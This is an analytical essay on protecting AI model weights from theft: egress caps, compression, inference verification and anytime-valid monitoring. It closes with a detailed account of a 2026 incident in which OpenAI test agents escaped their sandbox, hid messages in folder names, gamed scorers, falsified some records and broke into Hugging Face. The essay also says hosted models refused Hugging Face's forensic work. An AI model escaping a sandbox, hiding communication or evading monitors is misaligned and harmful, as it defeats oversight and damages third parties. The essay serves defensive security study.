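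But the proofs leave out a good deal. Anthropic's apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, and they exclude code that a program loads from elsewhere as it runs. They also assume that the hardware and the Linux operating system behave as their mathematical models describe, and such models can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which verifies a small operating system called xv6, reports finding 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the RISC-V model it relied on.

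A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. A proof that a program never crashes does not establish that the program gives data only to the right people. A proof would have caught the single sign-on flaw in the OpenAI break-in only if someone had also written down exactly who should be able to log in to which account.

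A memory-safety proof also does not expose a deliberate backdoor, because a program can handle memory safely and still do what a saboteur wants. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) proves memory safety for parts of a compression library in the xz-utils package. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor had hidden a backdoor in that package, partly in the files used to build it. Proofs about software also do not protect against bribery or the physical theft of a disk.

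### Insiders, suppliers and zero-days

A supporter of assume breach would reply that some attackers are insiders, some get in through a supplier, and others exploit flaws that defenders have not found. If every boundary can be bypassed, they would argue, a strategy that relies on boundaries will eventually fail.

Prevention-first security uses several boundaries so that getting past one is not enough. A bribed employee in an SL5 facility still needs a second person's approval and still faces the limit on outgoing data. An outsider with no network path to an enclave can do little with a zero-day in its software. An air-gapped network would have stopped the outsiders who used a contractor's login to access Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it would also have shut out the partners Anthropic meant to serve.

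These answers reduce the risk without removing it. Two employees can collude, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited. Nevo's list of attacks includes ways into air-gapped networks. A model running in the enclave might also try to escape or sabotage research. Many of the same defences would help, but the draft has no measures specific to that threat.

The objection about time is harder to answer. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but the weights need protection now. Nevo replies that a long wait is a reason to start early. Building the tools would give developers and the government the option of SL5 without forcing anyone to use it yet. Partial progress also helps, because a system that stops criminals but not the best intelligence services leaves far fewer groups able to steal the weights, and a state that steals a model has reasons to keep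 its copy from everyone else.

A developer can also begin with the models that would do the most harm in the wrong hands. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential" security, in which companies list all the models they use internally and apply stricter protection to any that pose more risk than their leading public model. These include versions without safety restrictions and versions trained to bring out dangerous abilities. They would need at least roughly SL4 protection. Securing these models is a smaller job than moving a whole company to SL5, and models that only a few employees use are easier to isolate.

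Stronger defences take time to build. Until they are in place, a developer facing a capable state has to count on noticing the intruder before it finishes copying the model weights.

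## Limits and checks on what leaves the data centre

A developer that might not notice an intruder in time can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. If the limit is low enough, even an intruder with complete control of a server needs months to send out a full copy of the model's weights. The measure appeals to both the assume-breach and prevention-first schools, because it is designed for an intruder who is already inside and still stops the theft, even if nobody is watching.

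Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, explained why upload limits suit model weights better than most secrets. Because weights are very large files, a cap on total uploads might protect them even on servers that an attacker has totally compromised, while still letting those servers answer customers. A cap would hardly delay the theft of source code or a dissident's emails, which take up little space.

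### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs is a simple division:

time to steal = compressed size of the weights / usable outgoing rate

A 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. Without compression, sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief can normally use less than the full cap, because the developer's real traffic shares the connection. Taking the whole connection would cut off customers and attract attention. Brown and colleagues consider a scenario loosely based on GPT-4, in which the model has 1.8 trillion weights and takes up 3.6 terabytes. Under their assumptions, a thief could extract at most 0.6 gigabytes a day from a text-only service, so stealing an uncompressed copy would take over 16 years. A cautious developer would still plan for a thief who uses the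 full cap, because the resulting guarantee holds however the thief behaves.

### How far weights can shrink

Developers commonly run models at two- or even fourfold compression. Going further tends to damage a model's answers or make it slow to run. A thief can put up with both, because he can rebuild the weights later on his own hardware and repair some of the damage with a little more training. Brown and colleagues report that this makes 16-fold to 100-fold compression possible, and they use a factor of 32 in their scenario. For a 1-terabyte model, the times become:

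| Outgoing rate | No compression | 16-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 42 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 2.9 days | 22 hours |

The evidence for the 16-fold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers used. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Its error in predicting ordinary web text rose more noticeably, from 3.28 to 3.69 on the usual scale, so the exam score probably understates the damage.

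A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. At 1.5 bits per weight, its exam score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even at 3 bits, roughly fivefold compression, it lost five points. The researchers gave this model only a twentieth of the retraining, and a patient thief could do more.

The 100-fold end of the range has the weakest support. It relies on Llama-3-70B, whose weights the method compressed 160-fold with little numerical error, but nobody tested whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions. Larger models seemed easier to compress without numerical error, which is a bad sign for frontier developers if the models also keep their performance. For now, 16-fold is a reasonable planning figure and 100-fold a worst case. Both factors assume that the original file uses 16 bits per weight, and they halve if the developer already stores its model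 at 8 bits.

Compression matters partly because a shorter theft gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is p per day and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. In the text-only scenario, 32-fold compression cuts T from 6,000 days to 188. With the assumed detection chance of 0.1% a day, this raises the thief's chance of success from about one in 400 to 83%. With a detection chance of 1% a day, the thief's chance after compression would be 15%, so the result depends heavily on how long intruders go unnoticed in practice. The calculation also leaves out the computing that compression requires on the victim's own servers, which might give the thief away.

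Developers cannot do much to make weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model for that purpose and made it 3% to 10% harder to compress, which hardly matters when weights can be compressed by a factor of 16. They also tried changing the stored form of the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of the model, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

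### When the answers outweigh the model

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* illustrates an egress limit with a single cable that can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day out of a server. Nobody can steal more than that in a day, even with full control of the chips, but the developer cannot set the limit below what its customers need.

A cap on outgoing data has to allow a service's normal traffic, which for a popular service may exceed the size of the model's weights. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, and the model is 3.6 terabytes. A cap just high enough for this traffic would let out a complete uncompressed copy in about 29 hours, or a copy compressed 16-fold in under two. If each user also received one image a day, the service would send about 150 terabytes a day. Adding half an hour of speech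 per user would bring the total to around 3,000 terabytes, and a cap that high would not protect the weights.

Greenblatt's proposal does not need outputs to be tiny. According to one reply in the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, it is reasonably likely that a lab's most capable model is comparable in size to the data it sends out in normal commercial use, and this is a core assumption of the method. The risk grows with usage. In another comment's example, where 128 bytes leak in every user session, a 0.64-terabyte model takes more than 40 years to leak out at ten million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion.

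The language model can run on servers that send only compact text to other servers, which then produce images or speech. The strict cap on outgoing data applies to the language model's servers, so the bulky media files don't count towards it.

The SL5 standard avoids the problem by protecting a different kind of use. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they require other controls where they are not. The assumption is plausible for a developer that keeps its best model for its own research. They suggest several ways to save bandwidth, such as placing systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry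 out.

The draft does not yet say how low the cap should be. If a developer wants the theft of a 1-terabyte model to take a year, even with 16-fold compression, the cap must be about 16 kilobits per second, or some 330 words of plain text each second. That could be enough for a modest research group to read a model's reports, but thousands of AI agents writing code might use all of it. The text service with 100 million users would need over 17,000 times as much capacity.

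Whether a year is long enough depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the end. The developer also has to count every place that holds a copy, because an intruder inside ten enclaves with the same model can take data up to the cap from all of them at once and finish in a tenth of the time.

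### Caps in hardware and in the network

A developer can limit outbound traffic in the software of its routers and firewalls. This limit is quick to set up, and the developer can raise it when demand grows. Anthropic, for example, introduced egress controls without waiting for special hardware. But an intruder who gains administrator rights over the equipment can also raise a software limit, and an engineer can remove it by mistake.

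A hardware cap uses a connection that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit. Changing it requires a visit to the site, so an intruder working over the network can't lift it, whatever passwords they hold. Thiergart and colleagues require this kind of cap for Weight Enclaves. They build on NIST's catalogue of controls, which also rates hardware enforcement as stronger than software enforcement. A hardware cap is less flexible, however, since a developer that underestimates its needs has to rebuild the link.

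They still want software around the hard cap to record who used the bandwidth, analyse traffic patterns and monitor for hidden data. The cap limits the damage if all of these measures fail. For most companies today, it is sensible to set a network cap now and build a hardware cap into the next facility.

Neither kind covers data that leaves by another route. The SL5 design moves bulk data between enclaves on encrypted disks. These transfers are the largest authorised movements of data, and their safety depends on encryption and the people carrying the disks.

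### Compressing the answers instead

The cap could be lower if the legitimate output took up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to shrink that output. Each uses a smaller language model outside the boundary to help rebuild the answer, so fewer bits have to cross.

The mildest method is lossless compression, in which a language model predicts each next word and the compressor uses few bits for words the model gave a high probability. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, this reduced text to 18% of its original size. Tuning the model to the topic of the conversation reduced it to 9%, or 10% when software guessed the topic from the user's question alone. Results on a second collection were similar.

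In the next method, the model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can before compression, which reduced the size to between 3% and 4% on 90 competition mathematics problems. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the short answers were as clear or complete as the originals.

These gains shrink if the thief also compresses the model. Compressing the 3 terabytes of daily text to 9% of its size leaves 270 gigabytes, and compressing the 3.6-terabyte model 16-fold leaves 225 gigabytes. A thief who used the whole cap would then need 20 hours, compared with 29 hours when neither side compresses anything. Lossless compression of answers therefore roughly restores the defender's original position. Rewriting would stretch the theft to about two days.

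In the most drastic method, Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts a problem and drafts ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the data centre, because the sending side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. These ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

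Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus right, Opus's answers to Haiku's questions corrected between 23% and 72% in the easier sets and between 7% and 38% in the harder ones. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems, and Opus had access to the correct solution when it replied. Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions, which worked nearly as well. On school mathematics, Opus's answers corrected 23% of the errors and Haiku's own answers 19%. On the hardest competition problems, Haiku did better alone, correcting 11% against 7% with Opus's answers. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the small model check its work, which requires no data from the large one.

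The researchers propose a layered service on this basis, in which the most capable models face the strictest caps and send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that writes the text. A billion requests a day at ten bits each would total 1.25 gigabytes, so a thief using all of it would need 180 days to extract the 225-gigabyte file. The security gain is large, but present evidence suggests that customers would get something close to the weaker model.

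Rinberg and colleagues tested rewriting and question-asking only on tasks whose answers a program can check. The lossless and question-based methods also require both sides to reproduce the same model's behaviour exactly, which is difficult because small rounding differences between machines can make the methods fail. Sending Haiku's questions into the data centre over a one-way link would solve this for the question-based method, since only outgoing bandwidth is scarce. The researchers also warn that an intruder could use their techniques to get more information out per bit.

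### Re-running the model to check its answers

A developer can also check that outgoing text came from the model. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one using a random number. If the developer records the "seed" that generates those random numbers, a trusted copy of the model can repeat every choice. If a compromised server altered answers to carry stolen data, its tokens would differ from the trusted copy's.

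Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments reported in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. The method estimates the probability that an honest server would produce each token, and flags tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

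This limits leakage whatever technique the thief uses. Each position in an answer can carry at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of tokens the checker would accept there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions is the most an answer can leak without being flagged.

The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using each to generate answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user prompts. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the amount of data that could leak to under 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry. In the paper's example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

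The baseline in that comparison is a thief who can use every outgoing bit. In practice, that would mean sending gibberish, which much simpler filters catch. Brown and colleagues estimate that ordinary-looking text can hide at most about 5 bits per word. Against that baseline, the slowdown is roughly 45-fold, which is still very useful.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper gives it as under 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. The method judges each token separately, so if answers are 500 tokens long, a rate of 0.01% would flag about one honest answer in 20, while 1% would flag nearly all of them.

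Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted copy can read the finished text in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing it token by token. The developer can also check just a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

The guarantee holds only if the checking server is free of the intruder and the developer logs every answer in a form that nobody can alter. The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the developer will check or to influence the random numbers. The method does not cover physical theft or side channels, such as signals in the timing of answers. A developer that assumes breach will ask why an intruder who controls the main servers would not also control the checker. According to the paper,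 the checker can be much simpler and almost cut off from the network, because it does not have to be fast.

The method only detects leaks unless the developer holds each answer until the check is complete and generates a new one if the check fails. Checking a sample of answers afterwards gives a warning that someone then has to act on.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any one answer, so the developer has to combine evidence over time. But a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm will raise many false alarms when repeated on thousands of answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that a developer can run indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

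Their method first measures honest traffic. Most honest mismatches occur where the model's two leading choices were almost tied, so a mismatch at a clearer choice is more suspicious. For seven levels of clarity, the method estimates how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at that level or above. It takes a cautiously high estimate, called q. Monitoring then works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. Each level has a running score that starts at 1, and after every answer the method multiplies the score by

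1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not. The stake λ depends only on earlier answers. If the server is honest, A averages no more than q, so the bets do not make money on average. A standard theorem says that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Adding another 0.5% for the risk that q was too low gives the 1% limit.

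The tests covered four open models, each with 250 honest answers for calibration and 250 prompts for testing. The researchers drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from the test results and ran the monitor on each. No honest sequence set it off, but all the sequences came from the same small pool, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would behave on a different service.

The monitor caught every sequence from an attacker who did not know the seed and was trying to leak 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. It took a median of 6 to 14 answers to raise an alarm, depending on the model.

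An attacker who knows the seed can stay closer to honest behaviour by leaking less, and the monitor's success against this varied widely between models. On Qwen3-32B, it caught all sequences at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but only 6% at 0.010 bits. On Llama-3.2-3B, it caught all of them at 0.036 bits and 46% at 0.018. Two other models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The monitor caught at most 2% of sequences on one, and none on the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Both models produce many mismatches even when run honestly, which makes leaks harder to detect, but four models are too few to show that the design itself is the cause.

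Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the earlier token-by-token method into an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. It went off on at least 98% of honest sequences and never on the attacks without the seed. The earlier paper left the alarm rule to each developer, so this result counts only against this crude rule, not the whole method.

Even the undetected leaks are slow. Brown and colleagues assume that at most 0.2% of a service's 100 million users work for the thief, and that a word is about 1.3 tokens. At 0.030 bits per token, the thief would receive about 5 megabytes a day and need more than a century to steal the 225-gigabyte compressed model. Checking text outputs can therefore protect a public service that a bandwidth cap alone cannot. Neither paper tests images, speech or video, which can carry far more data.

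Small secrets remain exposed, because at the same undetected rate a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 long answers. If that key opens another system holding the weights, the thief no longer needs to leak the weights slowly through the model's answers.

The 1% guarantee also holds only while conditions match those during calibration. A new model, different hardware or a change in customers' questions may require fresh measurements. The developer must take them while the server is uncompromised, because an active intruder's behaviour would otherwise be included in the baseline. Calibrating on more than 125 answers would allow tighter estimates and might catch some of the attacks that these tests missed.

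### The cost to customers and researchers

Customers would notice a tight bandwidth cap first at busy times, when answers queue to be sent. Holding each answer for a check adds further delay. Developers also speed up their models in ways that complicate checking. In "speculative decoding", for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, so more tokens are acceptable at each position and a leak could carry more data.

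Checking also requires the developer to log prompts and answers, and staff may need to read conversations that the system flags. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms, so that staff look closely only at accounts whose count passes a set limit.

Researchers would face the heavier burden under SL5. They would have to do any work that needs large volumes of data from inside the model in the Weight Enclave, where they could not write and test code interactively. If the enclave stripped out a model's reasoning to save bandwidth, anyone studying that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would also have to work inside the enclave.

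The ban on direct network links between enclaves also impedes training across several sites, because the computers normally need to exchange huge weight updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which each site trains separately for a day and couriers then carry the updates between sites on encrypted disks. They do not know whether developers could train frontier models that way.

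## Whether intruders are noticed in time

The race between a developer and an intruder comes down to a simple condition for keeping the weights safe:

time to notice + time to respond < time to reach the weights + time to copy them

Internal barriers make it take longer for an intruder to reach the weights, and egress limits make it take longer to copy them out. Most published figures on how quickly defenders respond cover only dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. They omit how long the victim then takes to act, which mattered a great deal in the best documented case at a frontier developer.

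### How long intruders stay hidden

The most widely quoted dwell times (how long intruders go unnoticed) come from Mandiant, a Google consultancy that investigates break-ins for other organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and therefore start as insiders. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that runs on network equipment, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

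The table compares these times with the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model, assuming the intruder starts copying on the day of entry. The slowest rate, 16 kilobits per second, is roughly the cap at which stealing a copy compressed 16-fold would take a year.

| Dwell time | Copied at 1 Mbit/s, uncompressed | Copied at 1 Mbit/s, compressed 16-fold | Copied at 16 kbit/s, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
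| 14 days (all cases, median) | 15% | All | 4% |
| 122 days (espionage, median) | All | All | 34% |
| Nearly 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | All | All | All |

A real intruder would need some time to find the weights, so the table is pessimistic on that point. But half of the espionage cases lasted longer than 122 days, so a developer that planned around that median would be unprepared for them.

Mandiant's sample also makes dwell times look shorter than they are. Like the Australian 85% figure, it covers only detected intrusions, so it leaves out the most successful spies. It also includes many criminals who want a quick payoff, such as ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand money. The overall median of 14 days is therefore a poor guide to how long someone secretly copying weights would go unnoticed. The rise from 11 days may reflect a change in the cases more than in companies'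 alertness. Mandiant attributes it largely to a group of intruders who hide for long periods, often in routers and similar devices that lack the usual monitoring. However, the sample covers more than 16 industries, and the staff of a small, closely watched system holding weights might notice intruders sooner than those of a typical corporate network.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024. The others heard from someone else, as OpenAI did when Hacktron broke in and reported it. Companies also commonly delete logs after 90 days, so a developer that discovers a spy on day 122 of an intrusion may have no record of how the spy got in or whether the spy stole the weights in the first month.

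Some attackers are also moving faster once inside. Often one criminal group gains entry and another carries out the ransomware attack. The median time before the first group handed over its access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine, low-level alerts as warnings of something worse. OpenAI had several such warnings in the summer of 2026.

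### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that can run programs and act over many steps without a person directing it. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's August technical report, which contains a dated log of the events.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes it as 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It could install software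 through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its internal network. That server had internet access, and many agents shared one login to it.

On 12 May, during training and weeks before the tests, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents tricked the server into fetching material from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI let the work continue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

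On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited an unknown flaw in the package server and made themselves its administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network for machines that would accept connections. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

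In hindsight, this was the best chance to prevent what followed. The advice probably came about because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so the scan looked like part of the test. Anyone guarding model weights has a similar problem, because a thief using an engineer's account will produce many of the same log entries as the engineer.

The agents kept using the server until it stopped working under the load late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an account that nobody had authorised, plug-ins that could run commands and other signs that someone had full control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used to become administrators, reported it to the server's maker, JFrog, and removed the shared login from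 new work.

The clean-up dealt with the damaged server but left its cause in place. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or appreciate what the agents' communication meant when they decided what to do on 5 July. Yet the responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect.

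OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. In *What Happened*, the commentator thezvi says it was insane to let the models carry on. That is harsh, because OpenAI's staff had found and closed a specific flaw, as a company normally would after a break-in. But incident response also means removing the intruder. The intruders here were OpenAI's own agents, and the restart gave them another chance at much the same environment.

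### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They had found another way to make the rebuilt server fetch things for them. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time hiding their messages in the names of folders.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked.

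On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. At 04:38 on 11 July, a specially made dataset caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal credentials. By 16:07 the agents were running commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

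OpenAI's security staff did not know about any of this. The next alert in the company's log is dated 19 July.

The agents' methods also made them harder for Hugging Face to spot. They placed commands in a public dataset on the company's own platform, and the compromised servers checked it every five seconds and uploaded their results there. Traffic between Hugging Face's servers and a Hugging Face dataset would not ordinarily look strange.

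### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits AI with discovering the break-in. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data, and a combination of signals led to the discovery.

The discovery came late, however. The post, dated a Thursday, places it earlier that week. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later reconstruction, which dates the last recorded action to Monday 13 July. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* explains that the alarm was not urgent enough to page anyone in time, and quotes Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln, who called this "the exact gap between seeing and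 stopping". Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

After discovering the intrusion, Hugging Face quickly closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and notified law enforcement. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried for that analysis refused much of the work, because their safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need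 it. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials and attack data in-house. Willison thinks such restrictions may leave everyone less safe, since attackers can avoid them and defenders often cannot.

A frontier developer can lift its own models' restrictions for its security team, but it would still have to check the models' work. Wijk and colleagues also had to give much of their reading to AI agents, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

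It is also uncertain how much the response shortened the intrusion. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and they do not know why. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, but it lost source code and credentials, and detecting the intruder could not reverse that loss.

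### The alert on 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's access rights. These concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Agents had turned back to that network, where on 13 July they had stolen the key that the package server used to sign its credentials.

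The alert came at 12:03 on a Sunday, which was 5:03 in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine through a publicly known Linux flaw, and they then gained administrator access to a whole cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

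The tool raised the alarm almost four hours before the agents took over the machine. A faster response could also have kept them from the secrets. All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, as did most of the break-in at Hugging Face. Four events are too few to prove a pattern, but better weekend cover is cheap compared with most of the measures either doctrine recommends.

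On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. The company said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but the team did so only indirectly, by noticing a later intrusion and following the evidence back.

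The second clean-up went much further. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and eventually removed the package server from the research environment. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible and locked away its weights. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed, so OpenAI took days to account for the whole family even with everyone looking.

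These events are hard to express as a dwell time. In late July, The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising what had happened. OpenAI's later log shows forbidden internet access on 26 May, eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done. But the monitoring tool detected the scan within about a day of the agents taking over the package server in June. If dwell time were measured only to the first alert, that detection would count as a success.

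### What newer monitoring would have caught

OpenAI has since expanded a different kind of monitoring, in which software reads both a model's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company says the current version would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their actions. One noted that it was attacking another company with a leaked credential, possibly outside the intended scope, and continued. But OpenAI tuned its monitoring for the investigation with this incident in mind, and a detector will do well on the case it was tuned for. A false-alarm rate would make the claim more informative, because people soon stop paying attention to a monitor that pages them every night.

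The agents also learned to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though always on a small scale. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

Paging staff earlier might not have helped without a different rule about what to do next. On 27 June the staff understood fairly well what was happening and still let it continue. Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers. If similar deadlines had applied to the alert on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03,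 an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

False alarms will interrupt research. OpenAI seems willing to accept that, and it has announced stronger monitoring across its development process, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The evidence for each doctrine

OpenAI's security lessons draw on both assume-breach and prevention-first thinking. OpenAI tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time, and it expects criminals and states to use groups of AI agents soon. Restricting access, dividing networks and authenticating strictly remain as important as before, but any one control may fail, so each security goal needs several independent controls spread across prevention, detection and limiting the damage. The security tools also need protection.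 Because small changes can reopen old gaps, OpenAI also wants companies to have AI agents attack their defences continually.

Supporters of prevention-first security can point out that the sandbox was less isolated than it looked, because every agent could reach a server that could reach the internet. The agents needed only to control that server. A sandbox with no such path would have kept them in without anyone needing to interpret an alert early on a Sunday. Ordinary hardening would have helped too. The Linux flaw was publicly known, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions a single shared credential at Hugging Face with the highest level of privileges. This fits Mandiant's wider experience, since Kutscher still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

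The case for assume breach starts with the package server's critical flaws, which were zero-days that prompt patching could not have removed. OpenAI closed the one it found on 5 July. The fix blocked new attempts to become administrator on 9 July, but by 13 July the agents had found another way. OpenAI had received three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face: the team's observations in May and the alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Pausing the evaluations after any of these warnings, until somebody understood the agents' behaviour, would probably have prevented the break-in.

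OpenAI therefore failed mainly in its response. It had working monitoring, but no rule required staff to stop the agents, and nobody made sure that the people in charge knew what others had already found. A developer could add more monitoring and still repeat this mistake. Forlini wrote in July that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, this would cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. Later disclosures suggest instead that parts of the company knew, but the company as a whole failed to act.

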